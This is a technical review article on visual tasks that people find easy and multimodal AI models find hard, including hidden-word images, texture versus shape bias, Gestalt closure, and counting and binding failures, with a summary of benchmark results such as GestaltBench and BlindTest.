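# Perceptual tasks that are easy for people and hard for multimodal AI models

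## How people and vision-language models take in an image

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Such models caption photographs, transcribe documents and answer questions about charts, yet they have failed at visual tasks that most people find trivial. One of these tasks uses a picture of a pink park bench under cherry trees in blossom, where white ornaments along the bench together form the word "Faith". In *GestaltBench*, Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed the picture to several models and asked them to name the English word. The prompt explained that the elements of the scene also form letters at a large scale, and it told the models to view the picture as if from a distance or while squinting. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answered correctly. GLM-5V-Turbo, from the Chinese company Z.AI, described a springtime scene with a bright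 pink bench and seven ornate white objects resembling chess pieces or figurines, but reported no word.

GPT-4o's success was unusual, since it found the word in only 18 of the 394 pictures of this type. The best of the eleven models found it in 33, or 8.38%. Seven people who answered questions about a sample of the same pictures scored 82.86%. *When MLLMs miss what humans read* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same failure in images from a content-moderation system. People could read the hidden words, but leading commercial models answered that there was no text.

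GLM-5V-Turbo correctly described the bench, the blossom and the ornaments, but it missed the word. Following the image from the file to the answer helps explain how a model can get so much right and still make this mistake.

### From pixels to an answer

Most vision-language models have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into numerical features, a small connecting network converts those features into a form the language model accepts, and the language model writes the answer. Alibaba's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of models with this design. The family's standard vision encoder has about 400 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while its largest language model has 235 billion, of which 22 billion are active at any one step.

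Before the encoder starts, software resizes the picture by rules that vary between models. According to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026), newer Qwen models let the number of visual tokens grow with the picture in small steps, whereas InternVL, another openly available family, works in whole tiles. The software then cuts the picture into square patches, commonly 14 or 16 pixels on a side, and lays them out row by row in one sequence. *Reading Images Like Texts* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out that two patches that touch vertically can end up dozens of places apart in this sequence. Position codes give the encoder the row and column each patch came from. In each of the encoder's layers, every patch then takes in a weighted mixture of information from all the others, which is called attention.

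Li, Zhao and colleagues also looked at what the features represent at different depths of the vision encoder in LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model. They removed the encoder's later layers and found the word in the language model's vocabulary nearest to each patch. Across 50 photographs, words for local attributes such as "fur" or "yellow" became more common from about layer 5 and peaked near layer 15, after which names of whole objects, such as "bear", replaced them. The method is rough for the early layers, because the connecting network was trained only on the encoder's final output, but it is clear enough that local attributes appear before objects.

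In Qwen3-VL, the connecting network then compresses each two-by-two block of patch features into a single visual token, the unit of encoded image that the language model receives. Qwen3-VL also takes features from three depths of the encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the language model. The visual tokens join the tokens of the user's question in one sequence, and the language model generates its answer from that sequence.

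This is usually where the model first combines the image with the question. The encoder has already finished by then, and it produces the same features whether the user asks about the season or the hidden word. If GLM-5V-Turbo follows the usual design, the advice to squint at the park bench reached only the language model, after the image was encoded. A person given the same advice can look again in a different way.

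### Coarse and fine detail

Squinting changes the range of spatial frequencies that a person sees. Spatial frequency measures how finely brightness varies across an image. Slow variation, such as the change from a dark hillside to a bright sky, is low frequency and conveys coarse shape. Rapid variation, as in bark, hair or the edge of a leaf, is high frequency. A common unit is cycles per image. For example, eight dark bands alternating with eight light ones across a picture make eight cycles.

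Oliva, Torralba and Schyns (2006), in *Hybrid images*, used this distinction to make pictures with two readings. They put one image through a low-pass filter, which blurs it so that only its coarse structure remains, and a second through a high-pass filter, which keeps only the fine detail. Then they added the results:

H = I₁ · G₁ + I₂ · (1 − G₂)

I₁ and I₂ are the two source images, broken down into their spatial frequencies, and G₁ and G₂ are blurring filters. One hybrid made this way looks like a tiger from close up and a cheetah from across the room.

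The switch happens because the eye can resolve only a limited number of cycles per degree of visual angle. Doubling the distance to a picture halves the angle it fills and packs twice as many cycles into each degree, so the finest detail disappears first. Squinting blurs the image, and shrinking an image file averages neighbouring pixels. Moving away, squinting and shrinking all act as low-pass filters. In a scene with hidden text (words formed by its coarse light and dark areas), they remove the fine detail that obscures the letters.

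Human vision has some tendency to begin with the coarse image. In an earlier experiment that Oliva and colleagues recount, people who saw a hybrid scene for 30 milliseconds named the coarse image, while those who saw it for 150 milliseconds named the fine one first. They did not notice that there were two images. Which image people use also depends on the task. When hybrid faces appeared for 50 milliseconds, people judged emotion from the coarse face, but used the coarse and fine faces about equally often to judge gender. This differs from an encoder that moves from local attributes to objects without access to the question, although the comparison is loose because layers in a network are not moments in time.

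People can also struggle with hybrid images. Oliva and colleagues write that once one interpretation of a good hybrid dominates, consciously switching to the other is almost impossible until the viewing distance changes. A person can step back to change that distance, but a model that receives a single fixed set of pixels has no equivalent unless someone supplies a second, smaller copy or gives it a tool for making one.

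### One hidden letter, measured in tokens

Suppose a model is given a square picture 1,024 pixels wide, containing a hidden letter 300 pixels tall and roughly as wide. Oliva and colleagues cite evidence that visual noise at about three cycles per letter obscures letters most, which suggests that readers rely on that band. Three cycles per 300 pixels is about ten cycles across the whole picture. The picture can carry up to 512, since each cycle needs at least two pixels, so the detail readers seem to rely on is at the very coarse end of what the file contains.

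Qwen3-VL cuts the picture into 16-pixel patches, which gives a grid of 64 by 64, or 4,096 patches. Merging them two by two leaves 32 by 32, or 1,024 visual tokens. (*VTCBench* (2025) gives the same rule as height × width / (16 × 16 × 4).) Each token covers a square of 32 pixels, so the letter is a little over nine tokens tall. Each square contains at most a fragment of a stroke, mixed with whatever petal, brick or ornament the scene has there. Attention lets each token carry information from elsewhere in the picture, but the letter exists only in the relation between many tokens.

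At one-eighth scale, the picture is 128 pixels wide and can carry at most 64 cycles. The letter's ten cycles survive easily, but most of the fine texture is lost. The letter is now about 37 pixels tall, barely taller than the area one token covers. The model may not see it at that size, because some models enlarge small images before encoding them. Keras' documentation for *Qwen3_5ImageConverter*, a tool that prepares images for the later Qwen3.5 family, gives a default minimum of 65,536 pixels, or 256 by 256.

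| Picture that reaches the encoder | Visual tokens | Letter height in pixels | Letter height in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1,024 × 1,024 | 1,024 | 300 | 9.4 |
| One-eighth scale, 128 × 128 | 16 | 37.5 | 1.2 |
| One-eighth scale, then enlarged to 256 × 256 | 64 | 75 | 2.3 |

Enlargement brings back no lost detail. It spreads the same blurred letter over more tokens.

Other models divide the picture differently. Anthropic counts one visual token for every 28-by-28-pixel patch in its Claude models, so the original picture takes 1,369 tokens and the letter is nearly eleven tokens tall. Google's Gemma 3 cuts an 896-pixel-wide image into 4,096 patches and averages their features down to 256 tokens, as *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes. If the picture were resized to that width, the same letter would be less than five tokens tall.

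Shrinking a picture removes fine detail and also spreads each letter over fewer tokens. If a model can read a hidden word only in the smaller copy, that result alone doesn't show which change was responsible.

### Grouping, and seeing how many

A letter scattered over nine rows of tokens is a letter only once something joins the pieces. In people the name for this joining is Gestalt grouping, the organisation of separate elements into a whole. The textbook example is a ring of dots: nobody drew a circle, yet a circle is what people see. The German psychologist Max Wertheimer described the regularities behind such effects in the 1920s, and Rutar, Markelius and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI*, review the best known of them:

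- Proximity: elements close together tend to form a group, so six dots with a wide gap in the middle look like two sets of three.
- Similarity: like goes with like, as when the red shirts on a football pitch separate from the blue.
- Closure: elements that form an enclosed figure belong together, even if the outline has gaps.
- Continuity: elements along a line or smooth curve look like one line.
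- Symmetry: symmetrical elements look like a single unit.

Critics long objected that these principles lacked an empirical basis. Rutar and colleagues cite more recent experiments that support several of them, including closure, continuity and symmetry. The same experiments found that no single principle is essential. Several together produce the impression of an object, and some combinations produce a stronger impression than others. On the park bench, similarity (the ornaments are all white), proximity and continuity plausibly all favor the same grouping.

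Grouping and spatial frequency are separate ideas, and a test can involve either one alone. In a ring of crisp black dots on white paper, every dot is visible without squinting, and the viewer only has to group them. Hidden text often involves both, because blurring leaves blobs of light and dark that the viewer must still assemble into letters.

Subitizing is the immediate, accurate recognition of how many items are in a very small group, without counting them. Adults can do this for up to about four items. If three coins are dropped on a table, most people know at once that there are three. With eleven coins, they have to count one at a time or in small clusters while keeping track of which coins they have already included, and they make mistakes when they hurry. A model that miscounts three well-separated coins has failed at something people do without deliberate effort. Tests of counting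 in models do not always separate numbers small enough to subitize from larger ones that people have to count. Overlap between items, as with interlocking rings, adds the task of deciding where one item ends and the next begins.

### What "easy for people" has to mean

Researchers have sometimes claimed that a task is easy for people without checking. Li, Cai and Wang (2025), in *SemVink*, built a set of generated scenes with hidden words and objects, and illustrated stepping back and squinting as aids for human viewers. They wrote that people resolve such images "instinctively" but reported no human score. Peng and colleagues later gave the 56 hidden-text images from that set to two readers, who were free to squint and recovered the text in only 35.7% of the images on average. Two readers are a very small sample, but this result is far from instinctive success. On Peng and colleagues' own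 collection of 1,076 images, six people reached 98.6 on ANLS, a transcription score out of 100 that gives partial credit for nearly correct text. Both collections hide words in the coarse structure of a picture, but people did far worse on the *SemVink* images.

So the comparison needs a measured human score from ordinary adults, not from the people who made the images and already know the answers. The adults must also have the knowledge the task requires. Nearly all of Peng and colleagues' images mix Chinese characters with Latin letters, and someone who cannot read Chinese would do badly on them however good their eyesight.

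For a fair comparison, people and models also need the same image and the same question. A person who hears "find the hidden word" has an easier job than a model that gets only "describe this picture", so part of the gap between them would come from the wording. Pu and colleagues gave three models one of the 60-question forms that their human participants had answered, and scored it the same way. The models got between 18% and 30% right, against 66.67% for the two people who had that form, a gap too large for the wording of the question to explain.

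Viewing conditions are harder to equalise. Letting people squint is fair when testing whether a picture contains a readable word, but the results do not show what people see at a glance. Testing that would require a time limit, as in the experiments with hybrid images.

Even a carefully measured human score can rest on few answers. The 82.86% for pictures like the park bench corresponds to 29 correct answers out of 35. That is enough to distinguish people from the best model, which scored 8.38%, but not to detect a difference of a few points. A test designed to bring out human strengths can also contain tasks that people find hard. On mirror-reversed text, participants in Pu and colleagues' study scored 37.14%, while GLM-5V-Turbo, which had found no word on the park bench, scored 78.50%.

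## Texture, outline and closure in image classifiers, 2018 to 2023

Earlier AI models also recognised the parts of a picture while missing the whole, as chat models now do. Between 2018 and 2023, most work on this failure concerned image classifiers, which take a picture and return a label from a fixed list. The usual list had 1,000 entries and came from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. The usual classifier was a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the image and combines their responses layer by layer, so that deeper layers draw on larger areas. These networks are now dated, but the tests researchers built for them shaped expectations for later models.

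Many researchers assumed that image classifiers combined edges into parts and parts into shapes, roughly as people were thought to do. *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016) supported this view, finding that networks trained only on photographs could account for human judgements of shape on several standard sets of images. But other experiments had shown that networks could still classify pictures whose shapes had been scrambled, as long as the texture was intact.

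### A cat with an elephant's skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made images of objects whose outline and texture conflict. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one image with the texture of another. In their best-known example, a cat's outline is filled with an elephant's skin. ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, labelled it an Indian elephant with 63.9% confidence, and no kind of cat was among its top three answers.

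The set had 1,280 images made from 160 photographs of objects and 48 textures, in 16 everyday categories such as car, bear and bottle. All four networks tested had correctly classified every photograph and texture before the researchers combined them. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise intended to limit further processing, and then clicked on the icon for one of the 16 categories. Their instructions favoured neither shape nor texture.

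The score counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a network assigns 20 of these images to the shape's category, 60 to the texture's and 20 to some other category. Its shape bias is 20/80, or 25%, because the measure excludes answers that match neither shape nor texture. People scored 95.9%, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

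The researchers then showed that the texture bias came largely from the training images. They repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained ResNet-50 on the result. Its shape bias rose from 22% to 81% with no change to the architecture. The retrained network also coped better with almost every kind of distortion they tried, except blurring, where it did worse than the ordinary network, possibly because it had learned from the paintings to rely on sharp edges. So even in 2018, a strong shape bias did not make a network better at using the coarse structure that carries hidden text.

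### Local contour and global outline

An object's shape includes both the small curves and corners along its edge and the way they fit together. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tried to separate the two. They began with pictures that had little or no useful texture. The first answer from VGG-19, the better of their two networks, was wrong for all 20 glass figurines and all 40 line drawings. It did better with 40 black silhouettes, where the correct label was among its top five answers for 20 of them. That fell to seven when the silhouettes were white on black.

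The network could classify some silhouettes, which suggested that it had some information about shape. The researchers then altered six of these silhouettes in two ways. In one version, they cut up the object and rearranged the pieces, which kept most of the local edges but destroyed the overall outline. In the other, they kept the overall outline but gave it a sawtooth edge.

| Version of the six silhouettes | VGG-19, correct label in its top five | People, after one second |
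|---|---|---|
| Pieces rearranged | 5 of 6 | 23.33% |
| Outline kept, edge made jagged | 0 of 6 | 91.67% |

The test used only six pictures, and the scoring favored the network, which had five guesses while people wrote down one name. But the difference in scoring cannot explain why people and the network failed on opposite versions. The network's errors also fit the researchers' account. Its wrong answers for the jagged silhouettes included poodles and other curly-haired dogs, whose fur has a similar edge.

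Baker and colleagues limited their claim to networks with ordinary training. They doubted that different training could produce sensitivity to a whole outline, but they left the possibility open. The repainted ImageNet does not settle the question, because a network can score well on shape bias by using local pieces of contour, such as the outline of a cat's ear, which stays the same when the cat's fur is replaced with elephant skin.

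### The dispute over closure

Closure, the grouping of a broken outline into one figure, is a more direct test of whether a network joins parts. Researchers reached opposite conclusions about whether networks show closure, partly because they measured different things.

Kim, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure*, compared a network's internal features for three kinds of picture: a complete triangle, three corners in the right places with the sides missing, and the same corners each turned the wrong way. Their measure was

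closure = similarity(aligned corners, triangle) − similarity(disordered corners, triangle)

A positive value means the aligned corners produce features more like those of the real triangle. In Inception, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, the value rose as the visible part of each side grew longer. The value stayed at zero when the researchers trained the same network on white noise, and they found no closure effect when they trained it on photographs with shuffled pixels. They concluded that the statistics of natural scenes might be enough to produce closure without a built-in rule.

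The training comparison is persuasive, but part of the rise could come from shared lines rather than from filling in the gaps, because longer corner pieces contain more of the actual triangle when they are aligned. An untrained network with random weights also showed a weaker version of the effect.

Kim and colleagues were replying to another experiment by Baker's group, which had concluded that such networks do not perceive illusory contours. That experiment used rectangles suggested only by notched discs at their corners. After extra training on complete rectangles, AlexNet could tell fat ones from thin ones even when the sides were missing. But when the researchers added noise to the images, they found no sign that pixels along the missing sides affected the network's answers, although they do affect people's. Kim and colleagues objected that a completed contour should appear in a network's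 internal features and need not be detectable in the pixels. Both results can be true, because the network may be able to sort the rectangles by their corners without completing a contour between them.

Two other studies tested how well networks classify incomplete figures. Amanatiadis, Kaburlasos and Kosmatopoulos (2018), in *Understanding Deep Convolutional Networks through Gestalt Theory*, covered parts of handwritten digits and reported closure up to about 30% occlusion. Zhang, Soydaner and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Gestalt Principle of Closure in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained the last layer of nine networks on complete polygons and then removed the middle of each side. Accuracy dropped sharply with 10% of each side missing but was still well above chance at 20% to 30%. The two groups saw a similar pattern, but Zhang and colleagues required stable accuracy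 as evidence of closure and so concluded that the networks did not show it. Their test also had no human participants, and it used polygons with up to twelve sides, which few people could tell from eleven-sided ones at a glance.

In *Finding Closure* (2024), the same group, Zhang, Soydaner and colleagues, repeated Kim's triangle test on nine networks. The measure rose with edge length in five of them, including Inception, and stayed near zero in the other four. When they replaced the corner fragments with notched discs, which make people see a triangle that isn't there, the effect was negligible in all nine. A further experiment tested whether completing a figure made two images easier to tell apart. From all the results, the researchers concluded that VGG16 and DenseNet-121 show closure, although DenseNet-121 was one of the four near zero in the first test.

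Biscione and Bowers (2022), in *Mixed Evidence for Gestalt Grouping in Deep Neural Networks*, found similarly mixed results for grouping in general. Most networks showed human-like effects for only a few sets of images, and only at the last stage of processing. Kim and colleagues note that people link fragments early in processing. Overall, the evidence suggests that some convolutional networks responded to aligned line fragments somewhat as if they belonged together, but there was little evidence that they completed a figure whose edges were absent.

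### Larger models, captions and prompts

Meanwhile the texture bias was shrinking. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, such as sketches, silhouettes and blurred photographs. The best models matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the sets, although people had only 200 milliseconds to look at each image. More training data helped most. Vision transformers, which use patches and attention, had a higher shape bias than most convolutional networks, but no model matched people's shape bias. Models also still tended to misclassify different images than people did.

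By 2023, the gap in shape bias between models and people looked much smaller. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reported a shape bias of 87% for one version of ViT-22B, then the largest vision transformer. This was the highest on record for a vision model. Most models scored roughly 20% to 30%, and people scored 96%. The result made it seem plausible that more scale would close the rest of the gap.

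The models in the 2021 comparison differed in more than size. One important model was CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images paired with text from the web, and whose image half later became a common vision encoder in vision-language models. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) found that CLIP models generally favour shape over texture, but that larger ones do not always have a stronger shape bias. With the same training data, the large version had a shape bias of 0.54 and a smaller one 0.63. Those two also cut the image into patches of different sizes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of model size. Further training on ImageNet labels weakened the bias, and more so at higher image resolution. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found that the bias survived further ImageNet training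 if that training still matched images with text. This suggests that learning from captions is itself a cause of the bias.

The figures are also less exact than they look. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) gives the large CLIP model a shape bias of 80%, while *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) gives about 60% for the same architecture. This roughly 20-point gap is larger than many of the differences that researchers have tried to explain.

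Gavrikov and colleagues were the first to run the cue-conflict test on a wide range of vision-language models. When asked to pick one of the 16 categories, the models had shape biases between 52.9% and 73.8%, well above those of the old classifiers. The researchers attribute part of this to language, but their comparison of eleven models with the models' own vision encoders provides only limited support. Shape bias was significantly higher than the encoder's in two models, significantly lower in two, and not clearly different in the other seven.

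The researchers also tried to change the bias through prompts. In one method, a language model repeatedly rewrote the question, using the resulting shape bias as feedback. For InternVL-Chat 1.1, this moved the shape bias as low as 49% and as high as 72%, with little effect on accuracy. The search used the same images as the test, so the range shows what is possible rather than what a user should expect. It was usually easier to steer models toward texture than toward shape, and using a larger language model from the same family did not make steering easier. Even people told to ignore shape and report texture still had a shape bias of about 70%.

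A prompt can only change how the language model uses features that the encoder has already produced. That helps when the features describe both the cat and the elephant skin. Prompting had much less effect when the researchers tried something closer to squinting. They made 1,200 hybrid images like those of Oliva and colleagues, each from pictures of two different objects. With a neutral question, InternVL-Chat 1.1 chose the coarse object in 34.5% of the answers that matched either object. The best prompt they found raised this to 38.6%.

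### Preferring shape and assembling it

Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that name either the shape or the texture, so it can rise because a model has become worse at texture. A model that names the shape in eight images out of 100, the texture in two and something else in 90 scores 80%. A higher score also does not guarantee that a model behaves more like people in other respects. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) describes further training that raised ResNet's shape bias but made its pattern of errors less like people's.

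Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, later built a test that doesn't make models choose between cues. They used an image generator to make 16 square patches that form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another, so only the arrangement distinguishes the two pictures. A model gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

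Across 86 models, this score and shape bias had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other. The methods that researchers had used to raise shape bias, including training on repainted photographs, brought little or no improvement on the anagrams. The type of training did matter. Of two vision transformers with the same design and nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, the one trained on category labels scored 23.61% and the one trained on images with text scored 77.78%.

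This is evidence against treating shape bias as a measure of human-like vision, but it doesn't show that models can't combine parts. The best encoders came close to the human score. The performance of DINOv2-B/14, one of the stronger models, collapsed when the researchers stopped patches in the middle layers from exchanging information with distant ones, so it was using the arrangement of the parts.

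The anagrams are still easier in one respect than a face made of rocks and trees, because the generator made every patch as part of an animal. Unlike the ornaments on the park bench, no patch is a complete object by itself.

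## Simple geometry and counting, 2024 to 2025

In the park-bench picture and the visual anagrams, a model has to assemble a whole from complicated parts. In 2024, researchers found that vision-language models also made mistakes on drawings of only a few lines or circles, with nothing hidden and no texture that could compete with shape.

Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, collected such drawings in a test called BlindTest. Eye exams inspired the test, but the researchers avoided real eye charts because questions already on the internet can inflate a model's score and GPT-4o read the charts well in early trials. Eye charts show single symbols with space around them, whereas the researchers expected models to struggle where shapes overlap, touch or lie close together.

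BlindTest has seven tasks, one of which has separate versions for rings and pentagons. The researchers tested four commercial models on these tasks: GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Task | Chance | Average of four models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the crossings of two bent lines (0 to 2) | 33.33% | 56.84% | 75.36% |
| Decide whether two discs overlap or touch | 50.00% | 86.70% | 90.82% |
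| Name the circled letter in a string | 5.77% | 79.36% | 87.88% |
| Count overlapping rings (5 to 9) | 20.00% | 39.44% | 66.46% |
| Count overlapping pentagons (5 to 9) | 20.00% | 30.99% | 77.71% |
| Count nested squares (2 to 5) | 25.00% | 74.99% | 92.08% |
| Count the rows and columns of a grid | 4.55% | 47.35% | 74.26% |
| Count single-coloured paths between two stations on a simple subway map | 33.33% | 48.90% | 58.19% |
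| Average | 24.00% | 58.07% | 77.84% |

The researchers varied the drawings systematically. For example, they drew the pairs of discs in four sizes, four orientations and three image sizes, at 16 distances from an overlap of a quarter of a diameter to a gap of half a diameter. Most of the other tasks used two or three line thicknesses, and the researchers asked every question in two wordings. Image size made little difference on most tasks, so low resolution was probably not the main cause of the errors.

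In a separate test, all four models could spell out the strings used in the circled-letter task, even with the red oval drawn on top. They failed only when asked which letter the oval surrounded.

### Crossings, letters and rings

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 90.8% on ChartQA, a standard set of questions about charts, but it counted the crossings of two lines correctly only 75.36% of the time. GPT-4o counted them correctly 41.61% of the time, not far above guessing. Accuracy fell as the lines got closer. Counting crossings requires the exact position of each line, whereas the overall trend is enough to answer many chart questions.

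When the models misidentified the circled letter, they often named one next to it. Familiarity helped a little, as the models scored between 0.46 and 13 points higher on the two real words, "Acknowledgement" and "Subdermatoglyphic", than on a random sequence of 20 letters.

Accuracy dropped most sharply on the rings. With five rings, all four models were at least 83% accurate. With six, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to nearly zero. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted more than five rings, it answered "five", the number of rings in the Olympic logo, 99.74% of the time. The test has equal numbers of pictures for each count from five to nine, so a program that always answered "five" would score 20%. Gemini scored 20.25%, so its score is a poor measure of its ability to count rings.

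The models gave the correct numbers of rows and columns for only 34.37% of empty grids. When Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues put one random word in each cell, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 26.13% to 53.03% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 59.84% to 88.68%. They suggest that the models were trained on more filled grids than empty ones, because tables in documents usually contain text.

To find out whether the models had misunderstood the questions, the researchers made easier versions of the pictures and kept the prompts the same. When they moved the shapes apart, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 66% to 100% on rings and from 78% to 100% on pentagons. Claude 3 Sonnet also reached at least 96% on separated rings. With three extra spaces between letters, Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the circled letter 95% of the time, and it named an adjacent letter in only 12 of its 40 remaining errors. In the others,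 it confused "q" with "g" or treated the oval as part of the letter, such as by answering "@" for a circled "a".

So the two Claude models understood the question and could count as high as nine. But spacing out the shapes did not consistently help Gemini 1.5 Pro, because it still tended to answer "five". On subway maps with straighter paths, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 30 points and GPT-4o only two.

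The comparison with people is weaker than it appears because the researchers expected people to score 100% but did not measure it. That expectation is reasonable for most of the pictures, but some are harder than the examples suggest. In the smallest images, the smallest discs are about 55 pixels wide, so a gap of 5% of that width is less than three pixels. Nine overlapping rings are also too many to recognize without counting. Careful adults would probably come close to 100%, but nobody showed that they would do so at a glance.

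In the conference abstract, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues suggested that dividing the image into tokens caused the failures. In the later version they attributed the failures to the language model instead, because linear probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's frozen internal features) could solve two of the tasks almost perfectly from the vision encoder's output. Longer reasoning did not help at the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning at length before it answers, scored 71.59%, against 72.75% for the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash. QVQ, an open reasoning model, scored 11.65 points below its non-reasoning counterpart, Qwen2-VL.

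### Describing the picture first

In *Are VLMs Really Blind*, Singh, Gupta and Garg (2025) disputed the claim that vision-language models are blind. They argued that the models could do better if they first described the picture, since captioning is closer to what they learned in training. In their method, a language model reduces the question to a few keywords, such as "count, intersections, circles". The vision-language model then writes a detailed caption based on those keywords, and another language model, Gemini Flash, answers the question from the caption.

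They tried this on eight tasks, some adapted from BlindTest. Average accuracy rose from 43.88% to 58.00% for GPT-4o mini, from 39.63% to 44.00% for Gemini Flash, and from 27.56% to 40.75% for PaliGemma, a small open model from Google. When asked only whether two lines crossed, GPT-4o mini improved from 58% to 96%.

Singh and colleagues found no statistically significant gain across the counting tasks. On nested squares, GPT-4o mini rose from 18% to 41%, but PaliGemma fell from 60% to 40%. On subway paths, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash each fell by one percentage point. The researchers attribute the lack of improvement to training data, because captions rarely state an exact number when a picture contains more than a few objects.

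Even the average gains are hard to interpret. PaliGemma was right 3% of the time when asked directly how often two lines crossed, far less than if it had guessed among zero, one and two. This suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer, so part of the improvement may come from having Gemini Flash write the answer. The stronger results, such as GPT-4o mini's on crossing lines, do suggest that some of the information was available but that a direct question did not elicit it.

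Newer models have since made much of this argument obsolete. *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance, lists BlindTest scores of 98.6% for ByteDance's Seed2.0 Pro, 97.5% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 84.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 77.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The best models have nearly solved the test, so it is no longer useful for comparing them. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet had in 2024, although the two results come from different groups and may not be exactly comparable. The drawings are also easy to generate and have been public since 2024, so a developer can train a model on thousands of similar ones. A high score therefore shows that a model can handle these drawings, but not that it has overcome whatever made them hard.

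### Interference between objects

Five of BlindTest's seven tasks involve counting, the skill that captions helped least. Cognitive scientists have offered two explanations, both based on research into human vision.

The first concerns binding, which means keeping the features of each object together. A picture of a red mug and a green plate has the same colours and shapes as a picture of a green mug and a red plate. To tell them apart, a viewer has to connect each colour with the right shape. When people have too little time, they sometimes report a combination that was not there, such as a red plate in the first picture. Psychologists call this an illusory conjunction. People normally avoid it by attending to one object at a time.

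Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, proposed that vision-language models' failures on pictures with several objects have a common cause. In their account, a model represents all the objects with one shared set of features, and the objects interfere with each other because the model has no good way to process them one by one. They tested GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

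Their first experiment was a visual search with between 4 and 50 distractors. In the easy version, the model had to report whether there was a green circle among red ones. In the hard version, it had to look for a green L among red Ls and green Ts, so neither colour nor letter alone identified the target. On the hard version, the models were about 90% accurate with five objects and got much worse as the number increased. The number of objects alone can't explain this decline, because the models made no errors on the easy version with any number of distractors.

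The second experiment asked the models to count between 1 and 20 objects. Accuracy was very high up to about five objects and dropped sharply from six, which is close to the human limit for subitizing. The models did best when every object had its own colour and shape, worst when all the objects were identical, and in between when only one of the two features varied. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to interference, which they expect to be greater between objects that share more features.

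This result fits the theory less well than the search result does. If ten red circles exchange their colours and shapes, they are still ten red circles, so an illusory conjunction would not change the count. The model could only confuse their locations. The prompt may also explain the result, because it told the models to describe each object before giving the total. A model can list a red star, a blue square and a yellow cross and then count the items on its list, but it has no distinct descriptions for ten identical circles.

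The third experiment tested the theory more directly. Campbell and colleagues asked models to list all the objects in scenes of 8 to 15 objects, and varied the number of feature triplets. A feature triplet is a set of three objects in which one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different feature. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet because the first two share a colour and the last two share a shape. A model shown these could easily report a yellow X by mistake. Scenes with more triplets produced more errors, as the theory predicts. Errors also rose with the number of objects, so the models seem to have a general capacity limit as well.

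Finally, the researchers tried to reduce the interference. The models had to decide which of two pairs of shapes matched the relations in a source pair, such as "same shape, different colour". The three pairs were shown either together in a single image or in separate images, one for each pair.

| Model and task | One image | Separate images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, choose the matching pair | 91% | 99% |
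| GPT-4V, report every feature | 85% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, report the relations within pairs | 88% | 98% |
| Gemini Ultra 1.5, choose the matching pair | 56% | 60% |

Splitting the image made GPT-4V much better at reporting what was in it, although the shapes and questions were the same. Gemini's small gain on the matching task is within the margin of error. Gemini reported every feature correctly in both conditions, so its difficulty with matching probably had a different cause.

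To Campbell and colleagues, binding errors suggest that a model represents colour and shape separately and combines them. A model with a separate internal code for every combination, one for "red square" and another for "red circle", could not mix up the features of two objects. Representing features separately should also help a model recognise combinations it has never encountered. The researchers therefore predict that if extra training removed binding errors by teaching the model a separate code for each combination, the model would generalise less well. They could not check this inside the commercial models they tested. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) later examined the internal features of vision-language models. It found that the models keep track of objects with a kind of index based on location, and it traced binding errors to failures of that index.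 This would also help to explain why identical objects are hard to count, since only location distinguishes them.

### Human response times and model accuracy

The second explanation comes from a group with several of the same members. In *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025) argue that models have no equivalent to how people work through a difficult image. People take longer, moving their attention from one part to the next. Models also work step by step when they write out their reasoning, but the steps are in text.

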